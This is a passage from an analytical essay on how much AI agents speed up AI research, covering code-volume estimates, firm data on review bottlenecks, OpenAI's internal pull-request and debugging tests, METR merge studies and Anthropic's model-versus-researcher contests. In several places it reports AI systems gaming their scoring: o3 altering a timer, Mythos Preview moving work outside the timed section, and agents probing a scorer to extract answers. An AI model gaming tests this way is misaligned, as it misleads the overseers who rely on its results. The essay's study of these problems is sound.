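Some of Kwa's own colleagues do not accept the uplift estimate. The most direct objection is that AI uses more lines of code to do the same job. In a METR trial with early-2025 models, the ten developers who could be compared added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. If the factor at Anthropic were 1.83, near the middle of that range, engineers would have written about 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for the extra lines, and Kwa's uplift estimate would fall to around 2.

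Readers of his analysis gave similar guesses. One thought models write 25 to 66% more lines for the same function, and perhaps up to twice as many if you include low-quality tests and instruction files for agents.

Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain most of the increase. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when the multiple was 2.5, and newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones in use then. This is a good argument about the models, but it is weaker about the people using them, since Kwa concedes that nobody trims the code once agents produce more than anyone has time to read.

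His METR colleague Nate Rush thinks several moderate effects could add up. If AI is 1.5 times as verbose and half of the rest has very little value, real code increases only about 2.7 times, and the simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also thinks no single metric is enough to understand what is going on at this stage.

Kwa infers that code must be quite valuable because sensible people spend their time producing so much of it, but another reader argued that one could equally infer that they spend their time badly. Lines of code are easy to count and companies boast about them, so staff have some reason to produce them even when they aren't useful. The same reader suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code. Such work can make sense for a business and still do little for research. Someone who builds software with agents added that his own work is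 short of good product ideas. Agents let his team test ideas more easily, but good ones arrive only about as often as before.

Kwa gives a lower limit on the value of code that may not be worth much. If someone chooses to spend an hour with an agent on a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand, they presumably think the tool is worth at least an hour of their core work. The tool is then worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as 25 hours of core coding. This limit is very low, and it also assumes that the person chose sensibly.

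Almost all of these objections lower the estimate, but counting AI's help with work other than code would raise it. Kwa assumes there was no such help, though by 2026 agents were also running experiments and reading results. An uplift of about 2 from code alone seems reasonable, though 1.5 and 3 are both still possible. Anthropic could narrow this range by following one reader's proposal to take samples of old and new code, have a model delete every line it can without changing what the programs do, and compare how much remains. Anthropic does not appear to have published such a comparison.

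### What happened at hundreds of other firms

Kwa had to infer output from code because Anthropic publishes no count of finished work. Chen and Stratton could observe both code and finished work at ordinary software firms, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The data cover code, calendars and the tickets that teams use to assign work and mark it as done.

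The economists compared firms that adopted agents at different times, because firms that use agents differ in other ways from firms that don't. Suppose one firm adopts in March and a similar one in September. The change at the second firm between those months is probably what would have happened at the first without agents, so any extra change at the first firm is the estimated effect. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by very different amounts, for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. Their argument is reasonable, but the method provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

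In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 718 firms up to March, agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The older autocomplete-style assistants had raised lines by 12%, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Chen and Stratton also counted completed projects and resolved tickets, which teams close when the work goes live. Neither rose significantly with agents, and the data ruled out a gain in output of more than 12%. Tickets might have become bigger, which would hide a gain, so they had a machine learning model predict how long each one would take an engineer, and the average prediction did not change.

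The paper's November revision uses data from 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) gives the new estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved tickets by 13.7%, though the estimate for tickets is on the border of statistical significance. So more work seems to be getting finished than before, but the increase is far smaller than the growth in code.

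Most of the difference is held up in review. The time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56%. Changes waited 60% longer for review to start, and the review then took 59% longer. The firms responded by moving people from coding to reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that work on coding fell by 23% and work on reviewing rose by 43%. Hiring more reviewers may not help much, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers seem to be catching most of the agents' mistakes.

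The reason review slowed is less clear. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, notes that pull requests did not get bigger, while the share that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled from 13%. That could mean that agents submit worse drafts or that review rules became stricter. A junior engineer told the economists that his company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. AI reviewers had taken over little of the work by March. Nearly 80% of the firms had them, but they commented on only about one pull request in nine.

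A second study found an even larger gap between growth in code and growth in results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and linked their activity to records of their AI use. Across the three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits rose by a cumulative 180%, but projects rose by only 50%. Pipeline Mag cites figures from a larger sample of over 500,000 developers, in which commits rose by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%.

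These results allow a crude check on Kwa's number. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, 1.44 times the code went with 1.137 times the output, so output grew roughly as code to the power of 0.35. If the same relation held at Anthropic, eight times the code would mean about 2.1 times the output. The larger GitHub sample had 3.4 times the commits and 1.3 times the releases, which gives a power of about 0.21 and, for eight times the code, about 1.6 times the output. Both estimates are somewhat below Kwa's 2.83.

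Such an extrapolation is weak evidence. Shipping business software is different from AI research, and a 44% rise is a poor guide to a 700% rise. Chen and Stratton also measure the effect of a firm adopting agents, even if many of its engineers hardly use them, whereas Anthropic's staff use them constantly and get the best models first. But the extrapolation points in the same direction as the objections to Kwa's estimate, and it is based on counts of finished work rather than assumptions about how people divide their time.

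### Review and testing at Anthropic

Anthropic had the same congestion. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, but verification, code review and security now did. She also pointed to continuous integration (CI), the system that builds the software and runs automatic tests on proposed changes.

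By September, Anthropic had published a post on the strain on testing, *Agentic coding is straining CI*, which reports that CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months. Running every test on every change is too expensive for a large codebase, so companies use software that runs only the tests a change could affect. Anthropic patched its version of this software three times before finding a lasting solution.

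Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that source control, builds and continuous integration (CI) had replaced coding as the bottleneck to building systems or doing research. It reported averaging about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and over 30,000 in September, and said it had moved to its own version control system.

The twelvefold rise in four months is much steeper than anything in the eightfold series, but it measures changes across the whole company, not lines per engineer. If code per engineer had grown at the same rate, Kwa's simple formula would multiply the 2.83-fold uplift by another 3.5, for a total of almost 10. That is hard to believe. More likely, agents now submit many more small changes, and the extra ones are worth less and less.

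Human review can't have kept up with this volume in its old form. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 changes, reading one day's merges would take 625 people eight hours. Anthropic has instead moved much of the checking to Claude. When Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai, it found that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful, since those bugs had got past some very good engineers, but the other two thirds would still have got through.

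The Claude Code team has described its methods in the most detail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team also says that nobody keeps the whole codebase in their head. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) adds that changes pass through automatic checks and AI reviewers, and that whether a person must approve them depends on the risk. The aim is to cut the time people spend on review without causing more faults in production.

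Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years for the firms in their data. If review keeps improving at its present pace, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off, but if review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341%. Woodruff worries that firms under pressure to speed up review will make it look faster by approving more changes automatically, since time to approval falls whether or not anyone understood the change. Counts of merged code don't show whether anyone understood it either. In 2024, a merged change at Anthropic had normally been written by one person and read by another. By autumn 2026, many merged changes had probably been neither written nor read by a person.

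## Tests that ask agents to redo staff pull requests

OpenAI tests whether an agent can produce a working version of a change that one of its employees has already made to the company's code. This comes closer to showing whether an agent could have done a particular job that an employee did, which a count of merged code can't show. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 44% of the time. The company has since turned to tests built from problems that delayed its own research.

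### From an employee's change to a pass or fail

OpenAI takes each task from a pull request in its own codebase. It restores a copy of the code to its state before the change and gives the agent a prompt describing what to do. The agent edits the files using command-line tools and Python. Hidden tests then check the result, and the attempt succeeds only if all of them pass.

Suppose an employee changed the program that loads training data so that it reads eight files at once instead of one. The agent would get the old program and a request to make it read files in parallel. The tests might check that the new version returns every record exactly once and stops cleanly if a file is missing. The agent can solve the problem differently from the employee, as long as its program passes the tests.

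Hiding the tests makes cheating harder. When METR asked o3 to speed up code for graphics chips, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer to record a very short running time. OpenAI also keeps agents off the internet during the pull request test to keep its code from leaking.

The agent's task is smaller than the employee's was, because the agent learns from the prompt that loading is slow and that the fix is to read files in parallel. Originally, someone had to notice the problem, decide that it was worth fixing and choose that solution.

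### What the system cards omit

OpenAI doesn't report in its cards how many pull requests are in the test, how it chose them, how many attempts a model gets at each, or how often people pass. It gives more detail about other tests. For example, it reports in the o3 card that it used 477 tasks from a public coding benchmark, with scores averaged over four tries, and 97 multiple-choice and 18 coding questions from job interviews.

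Small differences in score are hard to interpret without the number of tasks. The smaller o4-mini scored 39%, five points below o3. If each model attempted each task once, luck would often produce a gap that size between two equally good models on 100 tasks, but rarely on 1,000. OpenAI (2025) warned in its GPT-4.5 system card that its error margins can be too narrow for small sets of tasks. These margins reflect how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same problems, but don't fully reflect how much the problems differ in difficulty.

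The choice of tasks could raise or lower the score. A pull request can become a task only if tests can check it, which favours changes with a clear right answer over a redesign or an exploratory analysis. But OpenAI may have picked harder changes than its staff usually make. The company also mentions human-written hints but doesn't explain what they contain or whether every model gets them.

### Scores in 2025, and the tests that followed

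OpenAI has used the test since at least GPT-4o and o1, whose scores it copied from older system cards for comparison. By February 2025 newer models had scored higher. Deep research, an agent for long research questions, had the highest score, 35 points above GPT-4.5. In April OpenAI said o3's 44% was the highest, so deep research had probably scored between 35% and 44%, and GPT-4.5 below 10%.

OpenAI found that deep research and GPT-4.5 both scored 79% on coding questions from its job interviews. So a model could answer most of the questions OpenAI asks applicants and still fail at about nine in ten of the changes its staff make. This is good evidence that the pull request test measures something that short problems miss.

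Pull request tests partly measure skill with tools. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini, which beat both models on the interview questions, did badly on pull requests because it followed instructions poorly and confused the format for calling tools. A model can therefore score low because it can't work as an agent, even if it could write the code.

In December 2025 OpenAI was still running the test, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2-Thinking. By then the company had added a different kind of task, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, with 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Some had affected the outcome of large training runs. For example, a model might have to explain why a training run's measurements had started to look strange. The model gets the code and the files the run left behind, and has one attempt to identify the cause.

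These questions are closer to research than the pull request test is, because the prompt doesn't outline the solution. But there are only 20 of them, so each is worth five points.

Seven months later OpenAI replaced this approach. The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 contains no pull request test, and OpenAI does not seem to have explained why, though it did explain why it removed two other tests. It removed Monorepo-Bench because models were close to the maximum score. A monorepo is a single codebase that holds many projects, so this was presumably a later test on OpenAI's own code. It removed OpenAI-Proof Q&A because a review found that models could not solve some of the problems under the test's conditions. This could happen if, for example, the original team had relied on a clue that nobody saved.

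In April, a commenter in the forum discussion *GPT5.5 released* had already pointed out that GPT-5.5 hardly improved on GPT-5.4 in the four self-improvement tests in its system card. It scored about the same on two, better on one and worse on one, although it did well on other benchmarks. The tests may have had a low ceiling or included unsolvable problems, or the model may not have improved at research.

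The replacement set includes 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which experienced researchers had taken hours to days to fix. Six tasks test whether a model can rediscover misbehaviour that researchers found in real experiments, without hints about what to look for. Other tasks involve writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware and improving small models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points above GPT-5.5 on the set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI ran both models on the new tests, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have improved on the old ones.

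In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of 41 bugs. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The score was still below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" self-improvement ability.

The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), separates the tests that OpenAI uses to assess the High level from those it runs for information only. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

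| Test | What the agent does | Tasks | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Redoes an employee's change | Not stated | In use in December 2025, gone by July 2026 | o3: 44%; o4-mini: 39% |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Explains a problem that delayed a project | 20 | Dropped in July 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Monorepo-Bench | Presumably works on OpenAI's codebase | Not stated | Dropped in July 2026 | Close to the maximum |
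| Internal Research Debugging | Finds and fixes a bug in an experiment | 41 | Introduced in July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 78% |

### Why the employee is not a human baseline

The employee who wrote the original pull request never took the test, so o3's 44% does not mean that the model was 44% as good as she was. Her change defined success, so she would score 100% automatically. A human baseline would require somebody else to attempt the task, but OpenAI reports no case of a colleague starting from the same prompt and the same old code and facing the same hidden tests.

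A colleague would probably fail some tasks, because the prompt might be vague or a test might require something unexpected. The same published score for o3 would be less than half of colleagues' score if they passed 95% of the time, but nearly three quarters of it if they passed 60%.

The employee and the agent also worked under different conditions, and it isn't obvious which of them had the easier job. The employee probably knew the code, could ask people about it and could revise her change after a review. The agent got a finished description of a change that somebody had already shown to be possible.

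The debugging test has the same limitation. OpenAI knows roughly how long its researchers took to fix each bug, but it doesn't report having a second group of people try to fix them. The test also includes only bugs with known solutions, which leaves out any the staff couldn't fix, so people again score 100% automatically.

One of the newer tests includes a human result. An agent gets one graphics chip and must train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. The best human solution cuts the original training time by 72.38%. A typical employee would not match that record, but people and agents are at least pursuing the same goal.

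OpenAI's president estimates that AI already does most of the company's coding, so an agent probably wrote much of any recent "employee" pull request. A test built from those pull requests would partly compare a new agent with an older one rather than with staff.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

OpenAI's test also leaves out the review by colleagues that a real pull request has to pass. METR has twice used public codebases to examine how much difference this makes.

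In the first study, METR (2025) gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent passed the original tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes and judged that none could be merged without further work.

METR checked the agent's 15 changes for faults in five areas: the main function, test coverage, documentation, formatting and general code quality. Every change had faults in at least three of them. Only four changes had passed the original tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of those four mergeable, about a third of the time the whole job had originally taken. Across all 15 changes, the average estimate was 42 minutes.

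This is evidence that tests miss much of what maintainers want, but four changes give little indication of how often this happens. Even if half of all passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones one time in 16. METR's staff also weren't maintainers of these projects, which have unusually high standards, and they called their time estimates very rough.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much larger and fixed several of these problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that works much like OpenAI's test, with problems from open-source projects. METR paid four active maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 changes by five models, the newest from autumn 2025. The benchmark's tests had been passed by 265 of the changes. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had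 written a change.

The reviewers also assessed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier and accepted only 68% of them, so a merge decision depends a good deal on who is reviewing. This acceptance rate is the closest thing to a human baseline in any of these studies.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the reviewers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even so, the reviewers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests. The average gap between the test score and the adjusted merge score was 24 points, or 35 points without the adjustment.

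The size of the gap is uncertain, because 47 human changes are a small sample and METR's error margins don't account for this. If the true human rate were 55%, the same model would score 62% instead of 50%. If the rate were 81%, the model would score 42%. METR also found that merge scores were improving more slowly than test scores, but this result disappeared when it included only the best model at each date.

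If the same halving applied at OpenAI, only about 22% of o3's attempts would have been ready to merge. That estimate may be too low, because the agents had a single attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. Some rejections were only about style, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The merge rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Code quality matters a great deal in a library that thousands of people use, but hardly at all in a script for a single experiment.

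Results for newer agents vary widely with the method. In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that scores whether maintainers would merge a change. The best model scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest tasks, according to *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax. But in a study of more than 33,000 real pull requests by agents on GitHub, project owners merged 82.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers.

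Both figures can be right. On GitHub, people choose which jobs to give the agent and can discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them, and many of the changes may be easy. The 82.6% measures how often this whole process produces an acceptable change, and the process is closer to how staff at an AI company work. A benchmark of hard problems better shows what the agent can do alone.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

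Hidden tests can also reject good code. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, which means at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

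The most common flaw was tests that only one particular solution could pass. In one problem, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the task description, so an agent that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail. Other tests check for work that the task description doesn't mention. One original pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one.

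These flaws make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers, which makes them look better than they are. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled from a project's release notes that a new version had added a setting called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description didn't specify. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce one problem's description and solution from its ID number alone.

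OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review had counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had counted 249. Besides overly strict tests, the engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of all tasks, so an incomplete solution could pass.

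Meanwhile, the best models' scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have come from lucky guesses about what the tests required, and others from incomplete work that weak tests failed to catch.

The audits also suggest that METR's second study somewhat overstated the gap between test scores and merge scores, which it put at 24 points. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, because it had found an exception in only one of the 27 problems it checked. OpenAI's audit suggests that bad tests are several times more common than that. If so, maintainers would have merged some of the changes that failed.

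### Which errors carry over to a private codebase

Memorised answers should be much less of a problem in tests built from OpenAI's own code, since its pull requests aren't on the public internet. But OpenAI doesn't say in the cards whether it trains models on its internal code or on records of agents working in it. If it trains on either, a model could have seen the employee's solution or an earlier agent's attempt at the same change.

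Keeping the code private doesn't fix overly strict tests, vague prompts or tests that check too little. OpenAI says some tests in public benchmarks are too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change, not every possible solution. OpenAI's internal test may be better because people wrote its prompts and tests, but that may not be enough, since three experts had also reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has found such errors in its internal tests too. It corrected the grading of the pull request test and found unsolvable problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

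The difference between passing the tests and being mergeable should carry over as well, though its size depends on how strict OpenAI's reviewers are.

Outsiders can't audit any of this because they can't see the tasks. OpenAI could settle much of it by having employees redo 50 old pull requests they hadn't worked on, with the same prompt and tests as the agent. Reviewers would then say which of the human and AI versions they would merge. This would take a few dozen engineers a day or two.

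## Developers' own contests between models and researchers

OpenAI's pull request test compares the agent's work with an employee's past work, but nobody competes with the agent. Anthropic has made more direct comparisons, in which its models and people work on the same problem or choose the next step from the same point in a project. The models did better in most of these comparisons, by a factor of 13 in one case. But the people and the models rarely had the same amount of time, number of attempts or freedom.

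### Speeding up a small training program

From May 2025 to June 2026, Anthropic gave its new models code that trains a small language model and asked them to make it run as fast as possible. Each new model rewrote the code, ran it, timed it and tried again. Every version had to pass the same correctness checks as the original. The score was the original training time divided by the fastest time the new model achieved, so cutting an hour to 15 minutes would score 4.

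Claude Opus 4 scored about 3 on average in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, averaged about 52 in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4, and from this comparison Anthropic concludes that Claude became "superhuman" at this kind of work in under a year.

The human figure seems to come from a safety threshold rather than a direct contest. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats a speedup of more than 4 as equivalent to four to eight hours of human effort. This was one of several thresholds it had used to rule out dangerous research ability. The essay that makes the comparison doesn't mention how many people tried the task, whether anyone timed them, or how much time and computing power Claude had, so there is no basis for assuming equal conditions.

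In another task from the same set, the model's lead depends heavily on how much time the human is given. The task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human effort, 200-fold with eight hours and 300-fold with forty. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold, which is about 100 times the one-hour mark but only about twice the eight-hour mark. The training task has only one human mark, so we can't tell whether a person with a full week would reach 5 or 50.

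The models' scores have changed too. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had never specified the type of processor for the test, so each score depended partly on which machine was used for each run. It then repeated the test on one type of processor, with about 30 attempts per model.

| Model | Speedup as first published | Speedup in the June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 |
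| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42 | 60.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.61 |

Anthropic gives 42.42 here as the published score for Mythos Preview, although that model's own card gives 51.91, and Anthropic doesn't appear to explain the difference. The trend still holds, since Mythos Preview scored about 17 times as high as Opus 4 in the essay and 15 times as high in the re-run.

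The comparison with people is less reliable. Opus 4 had seemed clearly worse than a skilled person, but in the re-run it nearly matched the human baseline, which Anthropic left at 4. If that baseline came from people working on the same mixture of machines, it may need correcting too.

The score also depends on how long a model keeps trying. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 because it usually judged the result good enough after one more round of improvements and stopped. Mythos Preview sometimes cheated. It moved the real work into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, leaving almost nothing to time. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check the highest-scoring attempts.

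Hardware and luck can't explain a 13-fold lead, and a skilled person with one working day would almost certainly lose this contest. Anthropic no longer learns much from it, and didn't run the set for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September because recent models had passed the highest human marks on many of the tasks. METR tested that model on a similar training race and found it markedly better than earlier Claude models, but thought Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for such tasks.

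### Code that engineers had already tuned

Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, gives an idea of what happens when the starting code leaves much less room. It uses Gemini models to write many versions of a program, keeps those that do best on automatic tests and builds the next versions from them.

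Google had AlphaEvolve improve the rules for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the company's chips. Engineers had already tuned these rules by hand for the kernels used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve's version made the kernels 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the kernels must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up another widely used kernel by as much as 32.5% by changing low-level instructions that compilers had already optimised and that engineers rarely edit.

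Google compared AlphaEvolve's code with the code that its engineers had left in use. The engineers may have stopped tuning it because they had more valuable things to do, so the 23% doesn't measure how much better AlphaEvolve is than an engineer with the same time. Google did report that the work took days instead of months of engineering. The result is still more informative about real research than the 52, because the code was in use and the saving was real. A 1% saving on a very large training run can be worth a lot of money, but it would hardly change the pace of research. AlphaEvolve's results are more than a year old, and a newer agent might find more.

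### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Making code faster is a narrow job with a known goal. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a contest on a question that researchers have not settled, namely how well a strong model can learn when its only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI smarter than they are. The team did part of the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

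The weak model looks at two chatbot replies and labels the better one, with many mistakes. A model about eight times as large then learns from these labels. The aim is for the larger model to end up better than its teacher, as close as possible to how good it would be if it had learned from correct labels. The score is

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score),

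where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 65% of the time has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent proposed ideas, ran its own experiments and shared results with the others on a forum.

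If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also only tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents had the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and the chart in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows their progress starting at the human result, so they were continuing the researchers' work more than competing with it. The two people were also helping to run the study, not working as a separate team trying to win. The 23% is therefore a reasonable score for existing methods, but a poor estimate of what good researchers could achieve in 800 hours.

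People also chose a problem that suited agents, because success comes down to one number that software can calculate, and they built the datasets and the scoring. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered somewhat less than 69% of the gap, a little under three times the human result. The hints therefore added roughly 30 percentage points.

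The agents could submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring, and some abused this. An agent could change its answer to a single test question and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. On a coding version of the problem, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but repeated scoring on the same test can inflate a result even without deliberate cheating.

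Tests on other data are the best check of whether the agents' methods generalize. With some retuning, their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse. At least one of the agents' ideas therefore worked beyond the original dataset.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method failed to transfer, gaining only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it had recovered 78% of the gap in the original contest, not 97%.

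The method asks the untrained strong model which reply it prefers, wording the question several ways, and uses firm preferences to correct the teacher's likely mistakes. On Anthropic's production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they asked about preferences badly, because they had the model answer only A or B without reasoning first. They tried only one idea in one way, so the result doesn't show that the agents' methods fail on large models in general. There is also no evidence yet that the work behind the 97% result helped Anthropic train a better Claude.

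### Choosing the next step in a research session

In both of Anthropic's contests so far, people set the goal and software scored the results. Anthropic has also tried to test judgement, which is much harder to score. It collected real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before eventually getting back on track.

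Anthropic took 129 moments from researchers' sessions, showed various models only the work up to each moment, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. With that sample size, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but could be quite small.

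The selection of moments strongly favours the models. If somebody collected one researcher's worst decisions and asked an equally good researcher what she would have done, the second researcher would win most of the comparisons, because her own worst decisions aren't in the sample. Mythos Preview's score of 64% therefore doesn't mean it has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like and uses the human choice mainly as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

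Anthropic also tried 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. That sample is biased the other way, toward the researchers. If a fifth of researchers' decisions were detours and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong decisions would win about 29% overall. It would win half only if more than two thirds of all decisions were detours. This is only a rough guide, because real sessions also contain many decisions that are neither, but it suggests that the models were still well behind the researchers overall.

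Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge, a Claude model, was biased toward Claude's answers or toward longer, tidier plans. The 20% result rules out a judge that nearly always picks the model, but a milder preference is still possible because the judge had information in both sets about how the researcher's choice had worked out, which could outweigh a small bias.

Another problem is that the judge could see what the researcher's step had led to, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion. A detour that wasted an hour therefore looks worse than a sensible-sounding plan that would have wasted a day. The models also have a disadvantage, because a researcher may know things from conversations or earlier projects that never appeared in the session.

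Anthropic could fix most of this by having other researchers choose from the same 129 starting points and mixing their suggestions in with the models'. If those researchers also beat the original choice 64% of the time, Mythos Preview would be about as good as another researcher. Anthropic reports no such baseline. Without one, the result is decent evidence that newer models choose better than older ones when a project is going wrong, but very little evidence about how they compare with people.

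### Contests since the summer of 2026

A larger contest, from August 2026, appears to have used outside researchers rather than Anthropic's staff. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. For seven of these, they also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

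Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which the study team then implemented and scored with the same tests as the agents' methods. The people never saw a score or got a second try. The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, typically tried about 150 methods and saw the score of each. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the model and passed a check that the model hadn't lost general ability, so the agents had very little to beat.

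Because scores are noisy, comparing each side's best score also favors the side with more attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the highest-scoring one would appear about eight points better than it was. The highest-scoring of four human ideas would gain only about three points. Chen and colleagues point out this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

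A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, so its first ideas were usually worse than the best one a person had written without any feedback. But those hours cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, not counting the chips the agents trained on, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. If an experiment is cheap and software can score it, agents can try far more ideas that fail than people can for the same money.

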